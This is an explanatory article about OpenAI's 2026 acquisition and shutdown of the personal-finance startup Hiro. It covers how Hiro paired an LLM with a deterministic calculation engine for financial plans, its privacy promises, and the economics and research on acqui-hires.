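# OpenAI's acquisition of the personal finance startup Hiro

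## What happened to Hiro in April 2026?

Hiro Finance was a San Francisco startup whose app helped people plan their finances. On April 13, 2026, its founder, Ethan Bloch, announced that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had acquired it. Hiro stopped accepting new users that day. The app stopped working a week later, and Hiro promised to delete its users' data after May 13. Hiro's staff of about ten moved to OpenAI. Neither company published the price.

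OpenAI develops AI models that the public uses through ChatGPT and other companies pay to build into their own products. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, answers typed questions in ordinary prose. It runs on a large language model (LLM), a kind of AI that generates text by predicting one small piece at a time from patterns in an enormous quantity of existing text. The prediction usually involves some chance, so an LLM can answer the same question differently each time. This variation is harmless in a birthday poem but a defect in answers about money. Bloch told Penny Crosman on the American Banker podcast episode *Digit founder Ethan Bloch's new gig* that a model working from someone's transaction data may give a slightly different total each time that person asks what they spent on food delivery last month.

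Hiro paired an LLM with ordinary program code that did the calculations. A chatbot asked users about their income, recurring expenses and investments, and the software turned the answers into a financial plan, which set out what they wanted to achieve with their money and how they could get there. Users could then ask for what-if scenarios, which were versions of the plan with one assumption or decision changed. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI acquires AI financial planning startup Hiro Finance* (2026) gives the example of an investor who compares a plan in which an asset gains 5% a year with one in which it gains 7%. If left alone for thirty years, $100,000 would grow to about $432,000 at 5% and about $761,000 at 7%.

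Hiro wanted to build a "personal AI CFO". A chief financial officer (CFO) looks after a company's budget, borrowing, investments and taxes, and Hiro wanted an AI that would do the same for a household. General Catalyst, one of its investors, advertised this in its company listing, *Hiro Finance*, as the end of "app-hopping" between searches, spreadsheets, budgeting tools and accounts. The available product was narrower, and the CFO was still mostly a plan when OpenAI bought the company. In December 2025 the product's core was financial planning, with several lesser features. Bloch told Crosman that the goal for 2026 was to add portfolio allocation, tax planning and some estate planning, and that the team still had to invent parts of that.

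### The dates

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2023 to early 2024 | Bloch and his co-founder, Rushabh Doshi, start Hiro |
| November 2025 | The app opens to the public as a free test version |
| April 13, 2026 | Bloch announces the sale to OpenAI; Hiro closes sign-ups |
| April 20, 2026 | The app stops working |
| May 13, 2026 | Last day for users to export their data; deletion follows |

Hiro's planner stopped working seven days after the announcement. The export function, which is in the app's settings according to Banking Dive, was to stay open until May 13, giving users thirty days from the announcement to download their data.

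Thirty days was enough time to export data, but the seven days left to use Hiro were a harder limit because the export didn't include the program that recalculated users' numbers. Hiro could project a household's net worth over 45 years and redo the projection when the user asked about buying a particular house or moving to another city. Anyone in the middle of such a decision had a week to finish their comparisons. After that, they needed another tool or a spreadsheet to work with their figures.

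The app was publicly available for about five months. In the podcast interview, Bloch said he hoped to take it out of testing and launch a paid subscription within about six months. He sold the company roughly four months after the interview.

Published accounts disagree about when Hiro was founded. The Next Web's *OpenAI acquires Hiro, an AI personal finance startup* gives 2023, while Crowdfund Insider's *OpenAI Bolsters AI-Driven Financial Tools via Hiro Finance Acquisition* (2026) gives 2024. Bloch's own chronology roughly accounts for both. He left his previous employer around February 2023, caught up with Doshi about nine months later, and told Crosman that they started Hiro in early 2024. They seem to have decided to start it around the turn of the year, and "early 2024" is the best single date because it comes from the founder.

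The month of the launch is uncertain too. Crosman said the app had launched in November, but Libsyn's listing for the same episode, *From day-trading bar mitzvah cash to founding Hiro* (2025), gives October. November fits better with The Next Web's report that the app launched "roughly five months" before the sale. A limited release in October would explain both dates, but that is a guess.

Banking Dive, The Next Web and several other outlets gave May 13 as the end of the export period, the date Hiro would delete users' data, or both. SiliconANGLE reported that the deletion would happen on May 15, which looks like a mistake. A user who relied on that date and waited until May 14 to export their data might have found nothing left.

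### The farewell notice

Hiro published the news on its website in a notice with an FAQ for users, and Bloch posted it on LinkedIn the same day. The notice mostly covered the end of new sign-ups, the two dates, and how to export data. According to The Paypers' *OpenAI acquires AI personal finance startup Hiro Finance*, Bloch explained the sale as a chance to pursue Hiro's original mission at a larger scale, and he described the decision as taking shape during the talks with OpenAI's team.

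PYMNTS's *OpenAI Buys Personal Finance Platform Hiro* quotes Bloch's warmer LinkedIn post, in which he wrote that financial guidance had for decades been "too expensive, too generic or too hard to access" and that ChatGPT was "finally changing that". He had been much more critical of ChatGPT a few months earlier, around the turn of the year. In *Q&A*, an interview for the newsletter Acronym, he told Rachel that people making fine-grained financial decisions should use a product with verifiable math, and that the math in ChatGPT was very hard to verify: "It's kind of just vibes." The earlier remark is more informative, because founders tend to praise their buyers and because in it he identified the specific weakness that Hiro's team had spent two years working around.

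Hiro told its users that it would not share their personal data with OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI acquires AI finance startup Hiro, which built a "personal AI CFO"* (2026) also reported that no user data would transfer and that Hiro would delete all personal information once the export period ended. The promise was important because people had given details of their salaries, debts and spending to a small startup with a strict privacy pitch, not to OpenAI.

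Hiro promised in April only that its stored records would not follow the team to OpenAI. Some users' financial details had probably passed through OpenAI's systems already, because Hiro did not train its own LLM. Bloch told Crosman that it used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for some tasks and Google's Gemini for others, and using another company's model generally means sending that company the text of each request. By Bloch's account, the terms ruled out using the details for training. Since OpenAI had acquired Hiro by the time of the promise, keeping it was presumably up to OpenAI as well. The April reports came out before Hiro was due to act, so they describe only what it said it would do with the data.

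Hiro announced no product plans, so its users did not know whether its planning tools would return inside ChatGPT, and journalists speculated. SiliconANGLE thought a consumer planning tool might not be OpenAI's first priority, because OpenAI executive Fidji Simo had reportedly told employees in March that the company was moving resources from "side quests" to business products. It expected OpenAI to use Hiro's expertise in its tools for investment professionals instead. That prediction was reasonable in mid-April, but it looked weaker on May 15, when OpenAI previewed Finances in ChatGPT, a consumer feature that reads users' linked accounts and answers questions about them.

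### What the companies disclosed

Bloch announced the sale along with the team's move, and OpenAI confirmed it to TechCrunch, the technology news site that first reported the story. According to Banking Dive, OpenAI made no further public statement at the time. Bloch did not reply when The Next Web asked for more information, so nearly everything the public learned in April about the reasons for the deal came from his notice to customers and a post to his professional network.

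The price and structure of the deal are unknown. OpenAI may have bought the whole company, with its software, contracts and debts, or it may have taken selected assets and hired the staff. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI owns Hiro's planning software and is free to reuse it, although an outright purchase would normally give it ownership.

Hiro was backed by three venture capital firms: Ribbit Capital, General Catalyst and Restive. It never disclosed how much it had raised, according to The Next Web, and SiliconANGLE also describes the amount as unspecified. A figure of $6.3 million has circulated for a seed round, a startup's first substantial investment, but it lacks a good source and is unconfirmed. Because neither the amount invested nor the acquisition price is public, nobody outside the deal can say whether the investors made or lost money on Hiro.

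The Next Web reported that Hiro had about ten employees and that all of them were joining OpenAI. PYMNTS noted that the company's LinkedIn profile showed fewer than 50, which is consistent with ten because LinkedIn reports company size in broad ranges.

Several outlets described the deal as an acqui-hire, the purchase of a company mainly to employ its staff, usually followed by the closure of its product. According to Banking Dive, TechCrunch used the term because the app was closing and the entire team was joining OpenAI. Engadget drew the same conclusion from the shutdown in *OpenAI buys its second startup in a month*, and The Decoder saw "all the hallmarks" of such a deal. Neither OpenAI nor Hiro confirmed the description, according to The Paypers.

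The closure suggests an acqui-hire, a purchase made mainly to hire a company's staff. A buyer that wanted the app or its customers would probably not have shut the app down within a week and left the customers' data behind. But the closure doesn't rule out every other motive. OpenAI could have wanted the planning software as well as the people who wrote it, and the public events of April would have looked the same.

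### The $1 billion

Hiro's announcement said the company had helped its clients plan for and manage more than $1 billion in assets, a figure that was widely repeated. The money belonged to the users and stayed in their own accounts, and Hiro helped them think about it. Bloch told Rachel that the app did not move money for its users or buy and sell investments for them. The $1 billion was therefore not "assets under management", the standard measure of an investment firm's size, which counts the money that clients have put in the firm's charge.

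It is also unclear how anyone would check the $1 billion total. Users could describe what they owned instead of linking a bank account, and Hiro would build the plan from that description, so some of the total may consist of figures that people typed in.

The sum is also little help in estimating how many people used Hiro. It could come from a thousand households with $1 million each or ten thousand with $100,000 each. Bloch told Crosman that Hiro was for higher-income households that lacked good financial advice, so a fairly small number of fairly wealthy users is plausible. The sum doesn't indicate Hiro's income either. A human adviser who charged 1% a year on $1 billion would collect $10 million, but Hiro was free when Bloch gave that interview, and he had not yet decided what to charge.

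## How did Hiro work out a financial plan?

Hiro used an LLM for the conversation and a deterministic engine for the calculations, meaning code that always returns the same result from the same inputs. Ethan Bloch and Rushabh Doshi chose this arrangement after working together at Digit, an automatic savings app that Bloch started in 2013. Digit also had a chatbot, which disappointed Bloch.

### Digit's chatbot

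Bloch told Crosman that the idea behind both companies came from a short story by Orson Scott Card, in which an AI named Jane sorts out a space traveller's huge tax bill. He thought everyone should have a Jane. Digit's version was a bot that responded to a short list of texted commands. According to The Financial Brand's *Is Digit The PFM App To Finally Get America to Save?*, texting "recent" returned the last three transactions in a customer's checking account, "balance" returned the account balance, and "bills" listed upcoming payments.

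An algorithm ran alongside the bot and saved money for the customer. ThinkAdvisor's *A Siri for Your Finances* (2017) lists its inputs: the average, highest and lowest balance in the checking account, when and how regularly the customer was paid, the bills due in the next week or two, and recent spending. Every two or three days, the algorithm moved into a savings account a small sum that the customer was unlikely to miss.

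When Digit finished its pilot in February 2015, its users were saving about $1 million a month. Fortune (2015) reported three months later that the figure had passed $1 million a week, and by January 2017 it was more than $35 million a month. Digit's chatbot was much less successful. It could give a balance, but it couldn't help a customer think through opening a retirement account. Bloch told Crosman that the reply many people got most often was "I'm sorry, AI can't do that."

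Digit ran the bot alongside automatic saving for about three years, then dropped the bot in early 2018. A menu of icons replaced it, according to Celent's *Chatbots aren't dead, but they're definitely not a magic bullet* (2018). Bloch said that chatbots had not lived up to their promise, adding, "So we are done believing they will" (Anderson, *Digit Moves on from Chatbots*, 2018). He launched another chatbot less than eight years later.

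LLMs eventually changed his mind. He thought the first version of ChatGPT was good, but not something to trust with money. An LLM can discuss a retirement account for as long as the customer likes, which removes the limitation that caused Digit's bot to fail. But the bot's failures were obvious because it apologized, whereas an LLM can give a wrong figure in the same confident prose as a right one. Much of Hiro's engineering went into addressing this problem.

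According to Bloch, Digit helped a little over 3.5 million people save $9 billion, or about $2,600 each. The $9 billion is presumably a running total of everything Digit set aside, including money that customers later withdrew. Far fewer people used the app at any one time. It had 600,000 paying members when Oportun, a lender to people with modest incomes, bought it in December 2021.

The best-sourced price for that sale is about $211.1 million, which Oportun (2021) announced on completion and broke down into $112.6 million in cash and $98.5 million in stock. Oportun's *Unaudited Pro Forma Condensed Combined Financial Information*, a document for the US securities regulator, gives a lower figure of $205.3 million. It values the stock at its price on the day the sale closed, which was lower than the price in the agreement, though it also counts more cash. FT Partners, the bank that advised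 Digit, advertises a sale of $238 million. Bloch has said "around $250 million in 2023", but 2023 is the year he left Oportun, and his figure is well above anything the buyer reported.

### About twenty prototypes

Doshi started as a software engineer at Microsoft in 2003 and became Digit's chief technology officer in 2020, according to *Who is Rushabh Doshi, Co-Founder of Hiro Finance bought by OpenAI?* (Tiwari, 2026). In between, he was a senior director of product management at Facebook. He and Bloch left Oportun on the same day. Doshi spent the following months studying LLMs while Bloch took time off, and Doshi's findings persuaded Bloch to try again.

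They hired a few people they had worked with before and tried, by Bloch's rough count, 20 products. An early prototype pulled in a person's bank data and let them ask an LLM about it. Another used an LLM to control a web browser, log in to the customer's account at Chase, a large US bank, and pay a bill.

Shortly before Hiro's launch, Bloch said in *The Next Frontier*, a podcast episode from Flourish Ventures and This Week in Fintech, that the bill-paying prototypes "kind of worked". He said the team moved on partly because the technology was still unreliable, but also because customers found it easy to pay a credit card bill or sell a stock and needed help deciding how much to pay or how much of the stock to own.

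Digit had automated an action, and these customers were asking for help with the decision before it. That led the team to wealth management, the business of advising people on their investments, taxes and long-term plans. Bloch said a financial plan from a human adviser costs about $3,000 and takes around five hours, and that Hiro could produce one in 20 minutes for free. Those figures come from a founder describing his own product, and they compare a person who can notice what a client has left out with software that mostly works from what the client enters.

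Hiro began privately testing the planner in April 2025. Bloch said on the podcast that it would launch publicly around November 5 or 6, which is further evidence that it launched in November rather than October.

### From conversation to forecast

The planner first asked for the user's age and where they lived, then about their income and some of their main expenses. It built the plan beside the chat as the user answered, so the user could notice a misunderstanding early.

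The LLM first turned ordinary language into entries that a program can use. Suppose a couple type that they make 140 between them and spend about six grand a month. The engine can't use that sentence until it is converted into a household income of $140,000 a year and spending of $72,000 a year, each in the right field. The LLM has to work out that "140" means thousands of dollars a year, and that "between them" means the two salaries are already added together. Digit's bot failed at this kind of task, but LLMs do it well.

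Users could supply the same facts in other ways. AppfelStrudel's *Hiro*, a copy of the app's App Store listing, says they could link bank, brokerage, cryptocurrency and retirement accounts, as well as loans and mortgages. They could also upload statements or type in what they owned and owed. Hiro's *Your AI financial planner*, an unofficial copy of the company's home page, names Plaid as the service that linked the accounts. Plaid lets an app read customers' accounts with their permission, and under this arrangement Hiro did not see or store their bank passwords.

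Linking an account gave the planner an exact starting balance and let users track their progress against the plan. It helped less with the rest of the forecast, because bank records don't include when someone plans to retire or whether they want children.

The engine handled the next step. Bloch told Crosman that the team had built "a mini TurboTax" into it, after the popular American program for filing tax returns. Users gave their zip code and filing status (single, married filing jointly or married filing separately). The engine then estimated their income tax and the tax on their investments, and applied the legal limits on contributions. US law caps what a person may put into certain tax-favored retirement accounts each year, so a plan that ignored the caps could include larger contributions than the law allows. The tax model covered only the United States.

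The engine used all this to project the household's net worth (what it owned minus what it owed) over the next 45 years. Bloch told Rachel that since his late twenties he had kept a complicated spreadsheet of his own cash flows, assumptions and net worth, also over 45 years, and that checking the connections between its parts was always painful. Hiro's engine did the same job as that spreadsheet, and with the LLM, users didn't have to learn how to operate it.

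The engine passed its result back to the LLM, which put the number into a sentence. Users could also see the plan as a dashboard of charts or open what SiliconANGLE describes as a spreadsheet view with all the underlying data points. They could test a decision by asking about it in the chat. If a user asked about buying a particular house, the LLM changed the relevant entries and the engine reran the whole projection, so the user could compare the two outcomes.

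### Why the LLM did not do the sums

An LLM's totals can vary because it predicts digits the same way it predicts words. Even when the correct next digit is very likely, the model will occasionally produce a different one. It may also skip an item in a long list or count a refund as a purchase, and nothing in the answer will show the mistake.

Hiro's way around this was to give the LLM a tool. When a user asked what they had spent on DoorDash, a food delivery service, the LLM did not read through the transactions and add them up. It sent a request to a database. In the standard language for such requests, one for November 2025 might look like this (the example is an illustration, not Hiro's code):

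`SELECT SUM(amount) FROM transactions WHERE merchant = 'DoorDash' AND date BETWEEN '2025-11-01' AND '2025-11-30'`

The database finds every matching row, adds the amounts exactly and returns the total. The same request on the same records always gives the same total. The LLM only has to write the request and repeat the answer.

This reduces the uncertainty but doesn't remove it. If the user asks about "food delivery" instead of DoorDash, the LLM might include Uber Eats, and perhaps the supermarket's delivery service, one day and leave them out the next. Both totals would be correct sums, but of different purchases. However, a person can read the request and see which purchases it covers, which is much harder when the total comes straight from a model.

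The financial plan worked on the same principle, but with a much larger program in place of the database request. Bloch gave the example of a forecast of a $10 million net worth in some future year. A user could refresh the page a hundred times and the figure would not change. Bloch said the LLM was "typically" never doing math inside Hiro, which allows for exceptions he did not describe.

Hiro called this "verifiable math". The figures were repeatable because code calculated them, and users could inspect the assumptions and trace how the software had reached its conclusion. Repeatability is less useful if users can't inspect the calculation, because a program with a mistake in its tax table will return the same wrong tax every time.

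Determinism is still essential for comparing scenarios. Suppose a forecast of $1 million varied by up to 3% in either direction each time the user ran it. Two runs of the identical plan could then differ by up to $60,000, so a user couldn't tell from comparing two runs whether a new car would cost them $40,000 by retirement. With a deterministic engine, any difference between two scenarios comes from the entries that changed.

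Bloch's complaint that math in ChatGPT was "kind of just vibes" was about the lack of this machinery, and Hiro promised on its home page that its own math was "not just vibes". The complaint was fair about a chatbot that does arithmetic without running code, but a little unfair to ChatGPT, which has been able to write and run small programs since 2023. Such a program does the arithmetic properly, but ChatGPT writes a new one each time, which may treat taxes or inflation differently from the last, and few people with a question about their mortgage will read the code. Hiro used one engine for everyone, so its team could correct an error once and the correction would remain in place.

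BusinessGhana's *OpenAI has bought AI personal finance startup Hiro*, a reprint of TechCrunch's report, says that Hiro was accurate because it was "specifically trained" for financial math, which suggests a special model. That doesn't fit well with Bloch's account, in which Hiro used other companies' models and left the math to code. Bloch's account is more detailed and is the better guide. The report also says that leading models have become much better at math over the past couple of years. That weakens the case for not letting an LLM do the math, but there is still a case for giving customers figures they can check.

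Other companies reached similar designs. Kepler, which makes research software for investment firms, uses an LLM to interpret questions and deterministic code to verify the answers. According to Anthropic's *How Kepler built verifiable AI for financial services with Claude*, Kepler's founders spoke with 147 financial firms before they started, and heard at almost all of them that people wanted AI for research but did not trust its output. Hiro's split was therefore a sensible engineering choice that another capable team could have made.

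### A worked forecast

The core of any such projection is a rule for getting from one year to the next. In its simplest form, which leaves out taxes, debts and changes in income, the rule is:

W(t+1) = (1 + r) × W(t) + s

W(t) is the household's wealth at the end of year t, r is the yearly return on its investments, and s is the amount it adds at the end of each year. A household that starts with $100,000, earns 5% and adds $10,000 has $105,000 + $10,000 = $115,000 after one year. The program applies the same rule to that result to get $130,750 after two years, and repeats this for as many years as the user chooses.

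The table follows this household at SiliconANGLE's two example returns, 5% and 7%, with balances rounded to the nearest thousand.

| End of year | Paid in so far | Wealth at 5% | Wealth at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $110,000 | $115,000 | $117,000 |
| 10 | $200,000 | $289,000 | $335,000 |
| 20 | $300,000 | $596,000 | $797,000 |
| 30 | $400,000 | $1,097,000 | $1,706,000 |
| 45 | $550,000 | $2,496,000 | $4,958,000 |

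After 30 years, the household has about $1.10 million at a 5% return and about $1.71 million at 7%, having saved the same amount in both cases. The difference of roughly $610,000 is more than the total it paid in. After 45 years, the length of Hiro's forecasts, the balance at 7% is almost double the balance at 5%.

Every number in the table is calculated correctly, but at most one of the two columns can match what happens. Code ensures that the multiplication is right, but the return over the next 30 years could be 5%, 7% or something else. Checking the spreadsheet view can't settle this, because the return is an assumption that somebody has to choose. Hiro let users see and change that assumption.

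The forecast also depends on the assumptions about taxes and inflation. If tax took 15% of each year's gain, a 7% return would shrink to 5.95%, and the household would finish with about $1.35 million instead of $1.71 million. Real investment taxes are more complicated, which is a good reason to build a proper tax model. But the model contains today's tax law, and Congress will probably change that law several times during a 45-year forecast. If prices rose 2.5% a year, $1.71 million in 30 years would buy what about $813,000 buys now, so a user needs to know whether a forecast is in today's dollars or future dollars.

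A single fixed return also hides how much returns vary from year to year. Suppose someone has $100,000 and withdraws $10,000 at the end of each year. If their investments fall by 20% in the first year and rise by 30% in the second, they finish with $81,000. If the same two years come in the opposite order, they finish with $86,000. The gap grows over a long retirement, when an early crash can do lasting damage because the person is selling investments while prices are low.

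People used these forecasts to make serious decisions. In several interviews, Bloch described a user who left her job because Hiro had made her confident that she could afford time off. Others were working through a separation or deciding whether to leave the San Francisco Bay Area before having another child. The woman who quit may well have been right, but her confidence was only as sound as the assumptions about her spending, her investments and her chances of finding another job, and those chances are hard to quantify. Bloch himself told Rachel that people should not treat such software as an oracle, and compared it to a smart friend who doesn't know everything about them.

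### Wrong inputs

The engine could also receive the wrong facts. Suppose the household in the example is a couple who save $10,000 a year together, but the LLM records $10,000 for each of them. At a 5% return, the engine would forecast about $1.76 million after 30 years instead of $1.10 million. That error is larger than the difference between the forecasts at 5% and 7% returns. Rerunning the calculation or checking each step of it would not reveal the mistake.

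Many ordinary remarks can lead to mistakes like this. A person may mention a bonus without saying that it was a one-off, or give their salary after tax when the engine expects it before tax. A human planner makes these errors too, but usually knows from experience to ask. Hiro guarded against them by showing the plan on screen along with a spreadsheet view, where a careful user could spot $20,000 in the savings row. This check was less useful for the many people who came to Hiro because they didn't want to deal with a spreadsheet.

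No independent test of Hiro's accuracy is known. Its App Store listing averaged five stars, but from only 23 ratings, and users could not yet know whether a forecast for 2055 was accurate. *How We Built the First AI Financial Advisor with Full-Context Reasoning* reports that Origin, a rival app, tested its own adviser on the exam for certified financial planners. That exam measures general knowledge and would not detect an error like the couple's doubled savings.

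An outside researcher could have tested Hiro fairly simply by describing a few hundred invented households to the chatbot, counting how often it entered the facts correctly, and comparing Hiro's tax estimates with those from established tax software. This would have separated the LLM's mistakes from the engine's. The app stopped working in April 2026, so nobody outside OpenAI can run this test now.

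### Choosing the models

Hiro used its own test suite to choose among LLMs. Bloch told Crosman that the team ran each new model through the suite and compared it with the model already doing a given task. Hiro had recently replaced OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with the newer GPT-5.1 for many tasks. The suite is evidence that the team took accuracy seriously, but Bloch did not publish the tests or the scores, so readers can't use them to judge how accurate the app was.

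The separate engine made this kind of switching much safer. In an app whose LLM does the calculations, a new model can change every customer's forecast. In Hiro, a new model might interpret what people said better or worse, but once the entries were in place, the same code as before calculated the forecast.

### Privacy

Bloch compared Hiro's attitude to privacy with that of a Swiss bank. According to the App Store listing, Hiro encrypted users' data in storage and in transit to and from its servers, did not sell the data or share it with advertisers, and never used it to train AI models. Users who turned on a "max privacy" setting did not appear in the systems that Hiro's employees could see, and staff could view their information only if the users wrote to customer support and chose to share it.

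The setting guarded against curious employees, a risk at a startup where ten people may all have access to everything. It did not cover what happened to text sent to OpenAI or Google for processing. An LLM has to receive a question in readable form to answer it, so encrypting the data on the way there protects it only from outsiders. Hiro relied on terms that barred the model companies from training on the data. Bloch admitted that there was more work to do, and expected that Hiro would eventually have to run models on its own infrastructure to back its guarantee fully. The company was sold before it reported doing so.

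According to the unofficial copy of the home page, Hiro also used "aggregated and anonymized data" for analytics and business purposes. This is common practice and doesn't contradict the promise about training. Hiro's $1 billion total presumably came from such data.

### Advice only, and free for now

Hiro did not move money or trade investments, although Bloch said it might at some point. Users had to carry out its suggestions themselves, which can be a lot of work when the money is in several accounts and each sale has tax consequences. But a mistake in Hiro's forecast cost users nothing until they acted on it, so they had time to notice it. Digit's algorithm acted by itself, and the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, later fined Digit $2.7 million in a case over overdraft fees that its customers had paid.

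The app was free throughout its public test. Bloch planned to charge a subscription and to set the price when Hiro released its next major feature or the one after. He had been through the same change at Digit, which began as a free service funded by interest on its customers' savings and later started charging them. In the first nine months of 2021, Digit took in $29.6 million apart from interest, according to Oportun's filing, or about $5.50 a month for each of its 600,000 paying members. It still lost $2.5 million over those months.

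Hiro could plausibly have charged more than that, because it was aimed at wealthier people and competed with a $3,000 plan from a human adviser. To find customers, Bloch was counting mainly on users to recommend the app to friends and family. OpenAI bought the company while the planner was still free, so there is no evidence of how many users would have paid for it.

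## Why buy a company and close its product?

OpenAI hired Hiro's staff of about ten and let their app close. It could have offered them jobs without buying the company, but technology firms buy startups for their staff often enough that lawyers and investors publish guides to it. Much of the advice is about how to divide the money and keep the new employees from leaving.

### What changes hands

*Acquihire explained*, a guide from the venture capital firm CRV, describes three forms of acqui-hire. In an asset sale, the buyer acquires only what it wants, such as the code and the employment contracts, and not the startup's legal entity. A buyer can also pay for a license to the technology and a release that lets it hire key employees without a dispute over their departure. Or it can buy the whole company, including any debts and legal claims against it.

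Shareholders often prefer to sell the whole company because the liabilities go with it, and buyers may be wary for the same reason. Cooley GO's *What to know before acquihiring a team*, a law firm's guide, warns that a tiny startup can be harder to check than a mature company because it may have unclear ownership records, tax problems or agreements that nobody properly wrote down.

OpenAI and Hiro haven't disclosed whether OpenAI bought all of Hiro's shares or only selected assets, and the difference could affect Hiro's former users. If OpenAI bought the shares, it owns the company that promised to delete their data. If it bought only assets, that promise would normally stay with the old company, which no longer has any staff.

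### Who gets the money

The buyer pays the purchase price to the startup's shareholders, including its investors, and retention pay to employees who join the buyer and stay. Venture investors usually have a liquidation preference, which is the right to get their money back from a sale before the founders and staff receive anything for their shares. This right covers only the purchase price. OneGC's *Acqui-hire vs acquisition differences founders miss* points out that retention pay goes straight to the individuals.

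In a hypothetical example, investors put $4 million into a startup in exchange for a quarter of the company. The founders and staff own the rest, and a buyer is willing to spend $10 million in total.

| Purchase price | Retention pay | Investors get | Founders and staff get for their shares | Founders and staff get in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $0 | $4 million | $6 million | $6 million |
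| $4 million | $6 million | $4 million | $0 | $6 million |
| $2 million | $8 million | $2 million | $0 | $8 million |

At the highest price, the investors use their preference because a quarter of $10 million would be only $2.5 million. Moving the first $6 million into retention pay costs the investors nothing, but staff now have to stay to earn that money, and a former employee who still owns shares gets nothing. Beyond that point, every dollar moved comes from the investors. In the last row, they lose half of what they put in, the founders and staff gain $2 million, and the buyer spends the same amount.

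The people who approve the split may also benefit from it. The National Law Review notes that directors must act in the interest of all shareholders, but a startup's board often includes employees the buyer is about to hire. Nolan argued in the Hastings Law Journal that investors are the injured party in acqui-hires and that courts should examine these deals more strictly.

Investors rarely go to court over it. *Attack of the acqui-hires* (Primack, 2012) quotes what one person told the law professors John Coyle and Gregg Polsky that venture capitalists do instead: "They keep a list. And they tell their friends." Coyle and Polsky's own study, *Acqui-hiring* (2013), found no settled rule for dividing the money but predicted that investors would come to expect their original investment back. That would rule out the last row of the example.

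Hiro's investors could have been in any of these positions. If they put $6.3 million into its seed round, an unconfirmed figure, and had the usual liquidation preference, they would have had first claim on that much of the purchase price. The public doesn't know whether the price was that high or how much OpenAI paid the staff separately.

Retention pay usually includes stock that vests, which means employees earn it in installments by staying. Someone with $1.2 million of stock vesting evenly each year over four years would earn $300,000 a year and give up $900,000 by leaving after the first. Cooley GO adds that buyers often ask founders to "revest" some of the stock they receive for their old company, so founders who leave early lose part of the sale proceeds. Coyle, interviewed for Carnegie Council's *The Ethics of "Acqui-hires"* (2012), said that vesting typically took three or four years.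 On that schedule, Hiro's staff would have a financial reason to stay at OpenAI until spring 2029 or 2030, but neither company has published the staff's terms.

### Why not just offer them jobs?

Coyle and Polsky asked entrepreneurs, investors, buyers and lawyers in Silicon Valley why a company would buy a startup and close its product. California generally refuses to enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so a large company can recruit a startup's engineers without buying it. The professors concluded that the main reason for buying the company was social. Engineers who simply leave give their investors nothing, and other people in the industry hear about it.

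Coyle told Carnegie Council that founders also felt loyal to their investors, and that selling a company to Google made a better story to tell in a bar than abandoning it. According to Primack, large technology companies, as buyers, also wanted to stay on good terms with venture capitalists who might one day have something more valuable to sell.

Loyalty and reputation could well have mattered to Bloch. He had founded more than one company and might start another, and a founder would want to be able to approach Ribbit Capital and General Catalyst again. The bar story explains his case less well because he had already sold Digit for more than $200 million.

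Buyers may also want a team that already works well together. Sawicki's *Buying Teams* explains acqui-hires through the theory of team production, which concerns work whose value comes from joint effort. Gabor Cselle, who sold his email startup reMail to Google in 2010, told Carnegie Council that an executive who wants a new product can pull engineers off other projects, which may annoy them, or bring in a group that has already built something similar.

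This fits Hiro closely. Bloch and Doshi had worked together at Digit, hired former colleagues and spent about two years on financial software. But a company can recruit a whole group without buying its employer, and Primack points out that law firms do this all the time. The team's value explains why OpenAI would want all ten people, but not why it would pay Hiro's investors. Coyle and Polsky's account of reputation explains that payment.

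Cselle estimated that an ordinary engineer cost a large technology company about $250,000 a year, and one hired through an acquisition perhaps $750,000. For ten people over four years, the difference would be $20 million. According to Primack, buying a startup's shares lets a company pay this premium without upsetting its existing staff, because the newcomers' salaries can stay in line with everyone else's. Coyle cited an estimate of $3 million to $6 million for the median deal, with deals ranging from $200,000 to $50 million. These figures are from 2012, before the current competition for AI staff, so they are a poor basis for guessing what OpenAI paid.

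Lower taxes are another possible motive. Money paid for shares can be taxed as a capital gain, at a top federal rate of 20% if the shares were held longer than a year, while the top rate on wages is 37%. On $1 million taxed entirely at those rates, the difference is $170,000. But the benefit is uncertain, because Polsky told Primack that the tax authorities had a strong argument for treating most acqui-hire payments as ordinary income. It also doesn't apply to money that the buyer openly pays as salary or retention bonuses.

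A team that leaves for a new employer may face claims that it took its old employer's code or secrets. Buying the company or getting a legal release can remove that risk, but buying the whole company can also bring liabilities that the buyer would have avoided by only hiring the staff. According to Venture Capital Review, buyers' main worries are these liabilities and the chance that the staff will leave.

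### Do acquired employees stay?

Workers who join through a startup acquisition leave much faster than ordinary recruits, according to the best-known study, Kim's *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* (2024). Because all new employees are prone to leave, Kim, a management researcher, compared acquired workers with other new hires, using US Census Bureau data from 1990 to 2011. The sample included 230,000 workers who arrived through 3,700 startup acquisitions and 1.6 million regular hires (Recruiting News Network, *The challenge of retaining startup talent after an acquisition*).

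In the first year, 33% of the acquired workers left, compared with 12% of regular hires with similar skills and experience, according to an early version of the study cited in Somers's *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why*. A 2019 draft by Kim found that the gap was largest in the first year and wider among high earners, whom a buyer probably most wants to keep. Kim later told Knowledge at Wharton that acquired workers were twice as likely to leave as nearly identical people the same company hired in the usual way.

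One likely reason is that most people at an acquired startup don't choose their new employer, as regular hires do. Kim's draft gives the example of PayPal, where most employees learned of the company's sale only when it was final and public.

The study covered startup acquisitions in general, and the average one brought in about 62 workers, roughly six times Hiro's staff. A buyer that wants ten particular people has probably spoken to each of them and offered them a reason to stay, so they could leave at a lower rate than Kim's average. At his first-year rates, about three of Hiro's ten people would leave OpenAI by April 2027, compared with about one if they left at the same rate as ordinary recruits. With so few people, a couple of resignations would be weak evidence about whether the purchase had worked.

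Some of those who leave start new companies. In *Startup Acquisitions, Relocation, and Employee Entrepreneurship*, a later study of the same period, Kim (2020) found that acquisitions substantially increased the rate at which acquired employees did this, perhaps because the new owner gave their ideas a low priority. Bloch and Doshi left Oportun about 14 months after it bought Digit, and then founded Hiro. Kim's data end in 2011, though, and there is no known comparable count for AI startups.

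### Could OpenAI have bought Hiro to get rid of it?

Cunningham, Ederer and Ma argued in *Killer acquisitions* (2021) that established companies also sometimes buy a startup to stop its project before it can threaten their sales.

Suppose a startup is developing a drug that would earn $50 million a year, $40 million of it by taking sales from an established company's drug. If the established company bought the startup, the new drug would add only $10 million a year to its total. If finishing the drug costs the equivalent of $20 million a year, the startup would finish it, but the established company would drop it and patients would lose a drug that was worth developing.

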